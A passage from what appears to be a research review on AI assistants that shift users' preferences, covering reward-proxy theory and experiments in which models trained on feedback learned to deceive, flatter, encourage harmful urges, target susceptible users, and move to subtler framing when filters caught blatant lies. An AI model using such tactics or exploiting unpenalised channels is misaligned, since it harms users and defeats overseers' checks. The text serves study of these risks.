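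The developer can also reduce the assistant's reward for influence. Halving the 10 points per unit of shift in the original reward halves both c and f, without anyone having to model either channel. But those points come from Ruth's satisfaction, so halving them also reduces the assistant's reward for serving her well. Another option, from Holmstrom and Milgrom, is to restrict an agent's activities when its performance is hard to measure. For an assistant, that could mean allowing only fixed descriptions.

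The evidence for displacement among people is mixed. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) gave workers in Chinese factories incentives for quantity and had inspectors check quality without the workers' knowledge. Workers traded quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those with a flat-rate base salary.

Wang and Huang apply the theory to AI systems that divide a fixed amount of effort among dimensions of quality. In their model, the system puts too little effort into the dimensions that its evaluation omits. The shortfall shrinks when effort on a measured dimension also improves an unmeasured one. For example, training an assistant to offer balanced lists might also make its descriptions more balanced.

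They also argue that the gaps multiply as systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact. If each tool and each pair adds one dimension of quality, ten tools have 55 dimensions and twenty have 210. Channels of influence, though distinct from dimensions of quality, may multiply in a similar way. An assistant that can write to Ruth, keep her calendar, telephone her friends and make purchases has four tools and six pairs of tools.

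### What happens to attributes that the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) ask in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* how much damage an incomplete objective can do. They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person values, and her utility is continuous and strictly increasing in each one. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a shared constraint, such as limited time or money, forces trade-offs among them. An AI system receives a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes and increases in each of those. It improves the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

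By their Theorem 1, if this process settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some of the shared resource. The system could use that resource to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so the original state would not have been the best one for the proxy.

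Theorem 2 addresses how much this harms the person. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have at least that much utility is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either violates the constraint or brings utility below that level. If this compactness condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level. If the compactness condition doesn't hold, this guarantee fails for at least some proxy.

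Their example is a recommender that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because these are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four are at 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement quality reach 7.07 and the other two fall to zero, which brings utility to about 14.1.

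To apply this to Ruth, we describe influence by attributes of which more is better. These are her satisfaction, restraint in content (−c) and restraint in framing (−f), and the proxy omits the last. The reward formula acts as the shared constraint, since giving up restraint allows more satisfaction, but only up to f = 5. Beyond that, the annoyance from more framing outweighs the gain, so the assistant gains nothing by giving up more restraint. If 5 is also the most framing possible, Theorem 1 applies and predicts f = 5, as the calculation did. The unlimited losses of Theorem 2 don't follow, because restraint in framing can't fall far enough. The damage from an omitted channel depends on how far that channel can move people, which may be very little for a typeface and a great deal for the tone of a trusted adviser.

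The assumption that more of every attribute is better also fits framing badly, since Ruth may be better off with some framing, such as an encouraging word before a hard climb. The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use her utility, so the assistant still takes framing to its limit, but that limit could be harmless or even welcome.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition for predicting harm. It is too weak, because it can hold even when optimising a proxy does some good. Suppose utility is x + y, resource limits keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20, and x and y cannot be negative. The compactness condition holds, and a system that maximises x alone ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the system started at x = y = 3, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 if it started at x = y = 2. Compactness is also too strong, because it rules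 out every utility function with a lower limit, and a bad proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which compares outcomes with the present state. It holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Ruth's case can meet this condition. If the assistant currently pushes mildly, with c = f = 1, her reward minus the square of the shift is 14. With f at 5, that figure is −2c², which is at most zero. An assistant that keeps optimising under the content-only penalty will therefore leave her worse off than she is now.

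Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding the omitted attributes constant or updating the proxy regularly. If the assistant kept framing at zero, for example, the penalty c² would limit the shift to 2.5. Neth objects that their method of updating the proxy requires measurements of every attribute, and that people use proxies mainly because they lack those measurements. Holding framing constant has the same problem, since someone has to notice when it changes.

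### Including every channel with the wrong weights

A proxy can depend on every attribute that people value and still be wrong. Neth gives the example of an unweighted sum used in place of a weighted one, and notes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't cover such cases. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up this criticism by studying "tradeoff proxies", which increase with each of these attributes but may trade one against another at the wrong rate. In one example, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some tradeoff proxies are highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

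Their Theorem 6.1 applies when the set of possible states is bounded. It concerns the frontier, the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. There is a tradeoff proxy that takes people to a given level of utility or below as optimisation becomes stronger if and only if some state on the frontier is worth no more than that level. Including every attribute therefore ensures that the system approaches the frontier, but some states on the frontier may be very bad.

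A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if the set of states has an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural". They also stress that they prove only that harmful proxies exist, not how often training would produce one. Based on these results, they favour limits on optimisation, such as quantilizers, over relying on training alone.

A preference dynamics model that includes framing but underestimates its effect can have the same fault. Suppose the model counts framing at a fifth of its true strength, making the penalty (c + 0.2f)². With the original reward, c is 2.06 and f is 4.41. The true shift is 6.47, compared with 7.5 when the model omits framing and 3.33 when it gives framing the right weight.

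A much heavier penalty helps only up to a point if content can also move Ruth's taste away from thrillers. The assistant can list a few more histories while describing the thrillers warmly, with c = −0.77 and f = 3.85. The predicted shift is then zero, but her taste moves 3.08 toward thrillers.

### How an agent could discover framing

We have assumed so far that the assistant has found the most profitable amount of framing. In practice, it can find that amount only if its training or prior knowledge connects framing with results.

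If a simulated user ignores framing, its taste shifts by c alone, so the assistant's score in simulation is 10c − c² − f² − c². Framing only lowers this score, so training reduces f to zero. The assistant then shifts real people's tastes by 2.5, as the model predicts. If the simulation doesn't penalize framing either, training doesn't affect it, and the assistant keeps its initial tone, which may influence people by accident.

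The result changes if the developer continues to train the same assistant on people's actual ratings but still calculates the penalty from content alone. At c = 2.5 and f = 0, adding content no longer increases the assistant's reward, while a full unit of framing adds 9 points. Training can detect this gain only if the assistant varies its wording and the gain stands out from the ordinary variation in ratings. If ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, ten people for each wording are enough to make a gain of 9 about twice its standard error. A framing of 0.1 adds 0.99 points, which takes about 800 people for each wording to detect. A company with millions of users could detect much smaller effects.

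The feedback must also cover enough time for Ruth's taste to shift, because the points come from her satisfaction after that shift. An assistant scored only on her next reaction would learn which framings please her immediately, and these may not be the ones that change her taste.

Prior knowledge can replace some of this trial and error. Large language models learn from human writing, which includes much about advertising and psychology, so an assistant built on one may associate warm descriptions with sales before it interacts with any customers. But it also needs an objective that this knowledge would serve. An instruction to raise real sales gives it one, but training only on a simulated user that ignores framing does not. Simulated users built on language models are an intermediate case, because they may respond to wording, though not necessarily as people do.

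The riskiest arrangement therefore combines a reward from real people with a penalty from a model that has fewer inputs. A developer could create this arrangement accidentally by training on simulated users and then fine-tuning on customer ratings.

### How past framing distorts the estimate for content

A missing input also distorts what the model learns about the inputs it has. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose one unit of content and one unit of framing each shift taste by 1, and that past assistants used warmer descriptions for the items they recommended more heavily, adding 0.8 units of framing for each unit of content. The records then show taste moving by 1.8 for each unit of content. A model without framing as an input attributes all of this to content:

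learned effect of content = true effect of content + slope × true effect of framing

Here the slope is 0.8, so the learned effect is 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. If past assistants instead described heavily recommended items more plainly, with a slope of −0.8, the model learns an effect of 0.2.

These errors distort the penalty in opposite directions. With a learned effect of 1.8, the penalty is (1.8c)², which reduces c to 1.18. The assistant then leaves out content it would have used with the correct estimate, some of which would have served Ruth well. With a learned effect of 0.2, the penalty is (0.2c)² and c is 4.81, almost as high as with no penalty. Framing is 5 in both cases, so the true shifts are 6.18 and 9.81.

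The biased model can still predict well while the old habit lasts. If a new assistant had to add 0.8 units of framing for each unit of content, the estimate of 1.8 would give the right total, and the penalty would limit the shift to 3.32. But an assistant that can choose its wording freely gains by breaking the pattern, because the penalty falls as c falls and doesn't depend on f. Neth makes the general point that a correlation between a proxy and what people value may vanish once a system optimises the proxy.

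Accuracy on past data is therefore weak evidence of safety. Cross and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for continuous value functions on a bounded world. Some proxy will pass an accuracy test yet give the worst state its highest value, however small the error the test tolerates and however rarely it allows larger ones. They build this proxy by adding a narrow spike at the worst state, and they don't consider it a natural result of training. A preference dynamics model can fail without such a spike, because the assistant has a reason to move to exactly the combinations of content and framing missing from the records.

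Randomising content independently of wording would make the slope zero and the learned effect 1, but the penalty would still be c² and framing would still be 5.

### Penalties on predicted and on observed change

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues penalise the predicted change in people's preferences, because they want to judge a recommender before anyone uses it. The alternative is to measure preferences after people have used the system and penalise the measured change. If the measurement is accurate, it includes any change caused by framing. The penalty then becomes (c + f)² even if nobody has thought of framing, and the shift in the original example falls to 3.33.

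Some models re-estimate Ruth's tastes from her latest real choices. Their estimates will reflect changes that framing has already caused, but they still forecast the next change from content alone. A penalty based on such estimates can restrain framing only after it has begun to affect her.

Observed change is hard to attribute because people also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Suppose Ruth would have moved 2 units toward thrillers anyway. The penalty is then (c + f + 2)², and the assistant pushes by only 2 instead of 3.33. If she would have moved 2 units away from thrillers, the assistant pushes by 4.67, because part of the push cancels her own change, which lowers the penalty. Under a very heavy penalty, the assistant would cancel her own change almost completely, in either direction. Subtracting the average change in a holdout group corrects for whatever affects everyone alike.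 Individual differences from that average don't affect the best push in this example, because they add the same amount to the expected penalty whatever the assistant does.

Neth adds that the effects of optimising a proxy may appear late, and that it is hard to tell whether things are improving when some of what matters can't be measured. If the assistant itself asked Ruth about her preferences, it could also influence her answers.

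Wang and Huang object to single overall scores because a system can still change anything that doesn't affect the score. This is less of a problem for preference change if harm depends only on the total shift, since one measurement then covers every channel. The problem is more serious if framing does three times the harm of content. A penalty on the observed total still leads the assistant to push by 1.67 through each channel, because the total is the same whichever channel produced it.

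## Experiments with agents and simulated users

Several research groups have trained or tested language models in settings that reward influencing a user, mostly with simulated users. Their experiments show how readily models exploit a simulated user's weaknesses, and hint at what happens when training blocks the most obvious tactic.

### Training on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports an early experiment, from a time when developers were becoming interested in training chatbots directly on their users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model on the top sixteenth of the conversations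 as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, then generated new conversations. They used four settings.

| Setting | What raised the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Silence about a failed booking | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
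| Action advice | A good experience after a risky step, such as trying smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by mixing susceptible users with users who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful urges in them and behaved properly with everyone else. It could identify them from background notes that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In another run, half the users were susceptible and the notes distinguished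 them only by their liking red instead of blue, yet the model learned to target them even faster. When the opening messages were identical and the model could identify susceptible users only from the later conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of the others.

Such targeting is hard to see in averages. If an assistant shifts the tastes of 2% of its users by 10 units and doesn't change the rest, a comparison with a holdout group shows an average shift of only 0.2 units.

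But the simulated users' preferences didn't change in these experiments. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the model exploited flaws in how users gave ratings. Conversations had only one or two turns. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than with the short ones. The results therefore don't cover slow changes like the one in Ruth's taste.

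These experiments depend on the modest assumption that some real people reward bad replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that users preferred the sycophantic answers.

### Safety data and filters

One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

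The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read each conversation and remove those it judged harmful before the next round of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of this filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught the blatant cases, but the model being trained learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained.

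In the booking setting, by contrast, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Its influence shifted from false content largely to framing. This is the best evidence of displacement among these experiments, because the researchers compared training with and without the filter.

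Strictly speaking, though, the steering was not an unmodelled channel, because the judge had access to the whole conversation, including the failed booking. Its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, but it still misjudged the conversation. The filter also judged whether conversations were harmful, not whether they would change the user's preferences.

Subtler tactics can also be more effective. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (2025), agents that planned their manipulation scored lower on measures meant to detect it, but simulated users accepted their advice in 36% of scenarios, compared with 15% in the baseline.

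### Changes of tactic under goal pressure

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 existing models without training them further. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a person asks for advice or comfort, such as someone near retirement choosing between safe deposits and riskier investments. Each dialogue lasted four turns. GPT-4o played the user and also scored the tested model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. It also scored the user's resistance, from 0 for complete surrender to 1 for full independence.

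The strategies cover several channels. For example, fabrication changes the content a person receives, while emotional blackmail works on her emotional state. "Dependency" means suggesting that she can rely only on the AI. Yue and colleagues then changed the instructions given to two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. Under goal pressure, the model had to prioritize a particular outcome, such as steering the user toward one option. Under benign guidance, it had to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. DeepSeek-V3.2's scores changed as follows.

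| Strategy | Goal pressure | Benign guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabrication | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| False claims to authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Sham concessions and promises | −0.23 | −0.39 |

The simulated user resisted DeepSeek-V3.2 less under goal pressure and more under benign guidance. With GPT-5.4, resistance barely changed under either.

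Under goal pressure, the models influenced users less through false facts and more through emotion and reliance, but this may not be displacement. Neither set of instructions penalised fabrication more than the other tactics, and fabrication fell even further under benign guidance, when dependency and blackmail fell too. The baseline was also unusual, because the standard instructions already gave every model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. Some of the goal-pressure instructions asked the model to make the user more dependent, so part of the rise in dependency may come from the model following those instructions.

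Two of the 15 strategies, flatly denying facts the user had reported and defending an error after she had pointed it out, never appeared in the 13,000 main dialogues. Subtler tactics, such as redefining terms to play down a risk or blaming the user's sensitivity, were fairly common. Yue and colleagues conjecture that ordinary safety training strongly penalises overt denial and leaves models with the subtler tactics. The booking experiment makes this plausible, but they didn't compare models before and after such training. The models may also have had few chances to defend an error, because they can do so only after the user challenges one, and people asking for advice may seldom do that in four turns.

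Using GPT-4o in both roles further weakens the measurements. As the user, it was instructed to have a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the model touched on a weakness, so some of the yielding came from the instructions. Total manipulation and resistance scores correlated at −0.89, but the same judge produced both in a single reading. The judge was also instructed not to give zeros lightly. When 14 people scored 1,680 of the dialogues, their standardised scores correlated with the judge's at only 0.459. Akbulut and colleagues avoid some of these problems by measuring manipulative cues separately from changes in real participants' beliefs and behaviour. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) also studies belief change in people.

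### Models that follow their grader

A model trained under a penalty may not need trial and error to find what the penalty misses if it already acts on information about how its grader works. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

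*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* took versions of a model from different points in training and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other copy, the documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers on neutral questions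 of coding style.

If Ruth's assistant had this tendency and had learned that its penalty covers which books it lists but not how it describes them, it could start relying on descriptions without first testing whether they go unpenalised. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments concerned coding and automated graders, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

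### What a simulated user can reveal

A simulated user can respond only to its inputs, and only in ways that its program or training allows. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the susceptible simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement because the researchers had set them up to do so. The experiment therefore shows that training leads a model to find such a weakness, but not how many people have it.

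A language model that plays Ruth receives the full text of the assistant's messages, so framing can affect its replies. But it doesn't get tired late at night, and an offer on payday has no special effect unless the model's instructions mention the date. The simulated Ruth has no friends who might start reading thrillers because she does, and she can't come to rely on the assistant over several months if each simulation ends after four turns. A developer could add all of this, but would have to choose how strong each effect is or leave that to the language model. If an assistant trained on this simulated Ruth never learns to exploit timing, that may be because she doesn't respond to it, and real people still might.

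Simulated users may also make the opposite error and respond to things that leave people unmoved. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, see substantial promise in optimising models with simulated users, but the results depend heavily on the simulator. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulators and had 283 people compare them. Training with a language model told to play a user raised the assistant's scores in simulation, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time. With a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, the figure was 58%. Using a larger model for the role-play didn't help. The study measured the assistants' quality rather than their influence, but influence learned in simulation could also fail to carry over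 to real people. A simulator fine-tuned on messages is also limited to what messages record, so it can learn how people answer a warm description but not what they later tell their friends.

Simulated and real conversations can develop in opposite directions. *PRISM-X* (2026) measured sycophancy on both sides of a conversation, turn by turn. With people, it escalated, because more sycophancy from either side predicted more from the other at the next turn. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A simulation could therefore miss escalating flattery between a model and a real person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same kinds of task and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback. If simulated users already give high ratings, flattery can't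 raise them as much, so training may underestimate how much flattery raises real users' ratings.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent under a penalty on preference change while leaving it a channel that the penalty doesn't cover. The simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 experiment responded only to slates, so the agent had no second channel. Williams and colleagues let their model say anything, but they didn't penalise preference change.

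The closest experiment penalises false beliefs. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had one language model try to persuade another to view a house with a fixed list of features, such as its size and whether it had a garage. Their measure, "belief misalignment", is the increase, per seller message, in the distance between the buyer's beliefs about these features and the truth. Training against it reduced the normalised score from 0.42 for the original model to 0.11, but the seller's task reward also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40.

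The penalty covers only beliefs about the listed features, so a seller could describe all of them truthfully and still flatter the buyer or invent a rival bidder. The results for the trained sellers include only task reward and belief misalignment, so they don't show whether such tactics became more common. The most honest seller may have had no reason to use them, because its training appears to have rewarded it only for reducing false beliefs. A seller whose training also rewarded persuasion reached a misalignment of 0.29 and a task reward of 0.41. That reward is low, so there is no sign that this seller had found an effective substitute for deception.

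A direct test could use a simplified version of Ruth's assistant. The simulated user would be a program whose taste shifts by known amounts in response to the books on a list and the warmth of their descriptions. The assistant would choose the books and pick each description from a prepared set that people had already rated for warmth, so no language model would have to judge the outcome. The simulated user's ratings would follow its current taste, so the assistant could raise them by changing that taste through either the choice of books or the wording. Researchers would fit two preference dynamics models, one with wording as an input and one without, and then train copies of the assistant under four conditions.

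| Inputs to the penalty | Does the simulated user respond to wording? | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | How much warmth the assistant learns to use when nothing restrains it |
| Books only | Yes | Whether the incomplete penalty raises or lowers that warmth, or leaves it alone |
| Books and wording | Yes | How far a complete penalty reduces it |
| Books only | No | How much warmth the assistant uses out of habit |

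If the assistant's descriptions were warmer under the books-only penalty than under no penalty, that would be displacement. Equal warmth would mean only that the assistant used wording because it was unpenalized. Repeating the test with heavier penalties would show whether warmth keeps rising. A further test could use the method of Højmark and colleagues. Researchers would train one copy of the assistant on invented documents saying that the penalty covers wording and another on documents saying that it doesn't, then compare the copies' descriptions before any further training.

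The simulation would show whether training finds the uncovered channel, and how quickly. It couldn't show whether content and framing act as substitutes in real people, because the researchers would have decided that when they wrote the simulated user's program. To find that out, they would have to randomly assign volunteers to the trained assistants or to a holdout group. The subject should be harmless, such as short stories or types of tea. Kanwal and Tran note that people express different preferences when asked to choose, rate or price the same options, so everyone, including the holdout group, should answer the same neutrally worded questions before and after the experiment.

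One more group would receive the books chosen by the assistant with the books-only penalty, but with plain descriptions. The difference between this group and the group that read the assistant's own descriptions would measure the shift due to framing. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five would take about 400 people in each group.

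## Experiments on framing and hidden aims in conversation

A simulated user's sensitivity to wording comes from its programmer or from the language model that plays it, so only experiments with people can show how sensitive people are. The cleanest design gives everyone the same facts, varies how the facts are presented, and compares what people believe or choose afterwards. Most studies of AI change the facts and the wording together, which makes it hard to tell how much of the effect is due to framing.

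### Two kinds of framing

Equivalence framing means stating the same fact in different words, as when a shop labels mince 75% lean instead of 25% fat. Emphasis framing means choosing which true facts to mention. Ruth's assistant could describe a thriller as fast and set in Lisbon, or as 600 pages long with a weak ending, and both descriptions would be accurate.

The classic test of equivalence framing is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted, and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of this group chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths.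 The first would leave 400 people dead, while the second had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

A difference of 50 percentage points is very large, but framing can easily sway choices in this problem because the two programmes save the same number of people on average and nobody has a settled view of them beforehand. Some readers may also take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two descriptions aren't strictly equivalent.

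A preference dynamics model that receives only the list of books misses both kinds of framing. A model that also recorded every fact in the assistant's descriptions would cover emphasis framing, because the selection of facts would be part of the recorded content, but it would still miss equivalence framing.

### Summaries that change the tone

An AI summary can combine both kinds of framing, since it rephrases the original and leaves some of it out. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changes the tone. Language models summarised news interviews and reviews of electronics, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the label changed in 26.42% of cases. One reviewer liked a tablet's speed, lightness and choice of apps but was returning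 it for lack of storage. The summary kept most of the complaints but left out much of the praise, and the label went from neutral to negative.

Some of these changes may be harmless. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the method forces a single label onto texts that mix praise and complaint. The editor added that summarising an interview would be pointless if all parts of it mattered equally.

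UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a test in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. But the researchers had picked summaries that drastically changed the review's tone, for instance from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that only 1.4% to 2.2% of product reviews went from negative to positive when summarized, and that the most common change was from positive to neutral. If reversals in 2% of summaries raised stated willingness to buy by 32 points and the other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be about 0.6 points. Summary readers also had fewer facts, so the test can't separate the effect of wording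 from the effect of missing information.

The same earlier version contains a small example of one slant replacing another. When the researchers made a model less likely to use negative words, changes of tone in its review summaries fell from 14.5% to 13.6%, but the share of summaries that leaned heavily on the opening of the review rose from 7.0% to 18.4%.

Chatbot summaries that weren't chosen for their slant seem to have modest effects on opinion. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* covers an experiment in which people read about history. Their average opinion was 3.47 after a Wikipedia text and 3.57 after a chatbot's default summary, which is slightly more liberal. When the researchers told the chatbot to use a liberal framing, liberal, moderate and conservative readers all shifted in the liberal direction.

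### How much persuasion depends on facts

Another approach is to remove the instruction to persuade but keep the facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) did this with one group in an experiment where a language model otherwise tried to talk people out of believing conspiracy theories. That group's model simply supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, and belief fell by 11.62 points. The estimated difference from the group with the persuasive model was 0.55 points, with a 95% interval from −3.73 to 4.88. Cutting the model's messages to about half their length didn't detectably weaken the effect, and neither did telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them.

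Facts therefore accounted for most of the effect, although the interval is consistent with framing adding or subtracting a few points. The facts weren't identical across groups, because the model chose them separately in each conversation.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Instructing models to provide only accurate information sharply reduced their ability to promote the theories. Since such models can still choose which true facts to mention, this suggests that emphasis framing is a weak substitute for false content, at least on these subjects. However, the instruction may also have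 reduced the models' influence by making them more even-handed.

These results may not carry over to preferences, because evidence can count against a conspiracy theory but hardly against Ruth's liking for long histories. Framing may matter more when facts settle less of the question, but we can't tell from these experiments how much more.

Some influence comes from the conversation itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared conversations on British political issues with static messages by the same models. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, changing opinions by roughly 10 points instead of 7. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained a month later. However, a conversation can include more facts than a single message and can answer a person's particular doubts.

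*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a comparison in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a language model that argued against their view. The groups differed only in whether they believed they were talking to another person or to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind. A developer who trained a preference dynamics model on conversations with human salespeople might therefore underestimate an AI assistant's influence, even with complete transcripts.

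### Advisers with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an adviser secretly works toward a harmful result. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included products that didn't exist and products that would make the buyer dependent on them. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

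Participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three AI agents. The neutral agent tried to help. The second agent had a hidden aim, and the third had a hidden aim plus a list of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the good one.

| Agent | Money: to a harmful option | Money: to the good option | Emotional: to a harmful option | Emotional: to the good option |
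|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful financial switches, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden aim, which makes the gap about 27 points instead of 33.

The list of tactics made almost no difference to people's choices, though with about 39 people per agent in each domain, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Compared with the neutral agent, the agent with tactics shifted ratings of the hidden aim more than the agent with only a hidden aim did in financial decisions, but less in emotional ones. The tactics made the agent more conspicuous. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for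 the agent with only a hidden aim. Most people in every group found their agent helpful.

Sabour and colleagues didn't hold the facts fixed. An agent with a hidden aim recommends a different product, which changes the content, and the agent given a list of psychological tactics also invented information in 3.9% of its financial replies. A content-only model could therefore capture some of this influence. The result is a bigger problem for safeguards that look for familiar psychological tactics, since an agent without the list did about as much harm.

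Companies can give assistants such aims in a single sentence. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 scenarios. In one, an airline customer who is short of money can take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant always recommended the refund when it had no sales goal, but when instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

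Across the nine open models, a sales goal raised the share of replies that pushed the chosen option from 13.9% to 54.1%. The researchers also varied one sentence of the customer's message. When customers said that money was extremely tight, rather than no issue, the goal led the models to use their finances to persuade them more often, by 10.4 percentage points. For anxiety, the increase was 6.7 points. The two options stayed the same, so the assistants were fitting their arguments to the customer's weakness. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, rarely followed the sales goal. The study measured only replies, so it doesn't show how many customers would have taken the voucher.

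Exposing a hidden aim can remove much of its effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that named the model's tactics and possible aims during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less toward the aim. This seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where advance notice of persuasion made no detectable difference. One explanation is that evidence can still persuade people who know it is meant to persuade them, while a hidden aim depends on their trust in the adviser. But the interface also highlighted suspicious passages and explained how they worked, which is a much stronger intervention than a notice at the start.

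### Belief change in the PUPPET experiment

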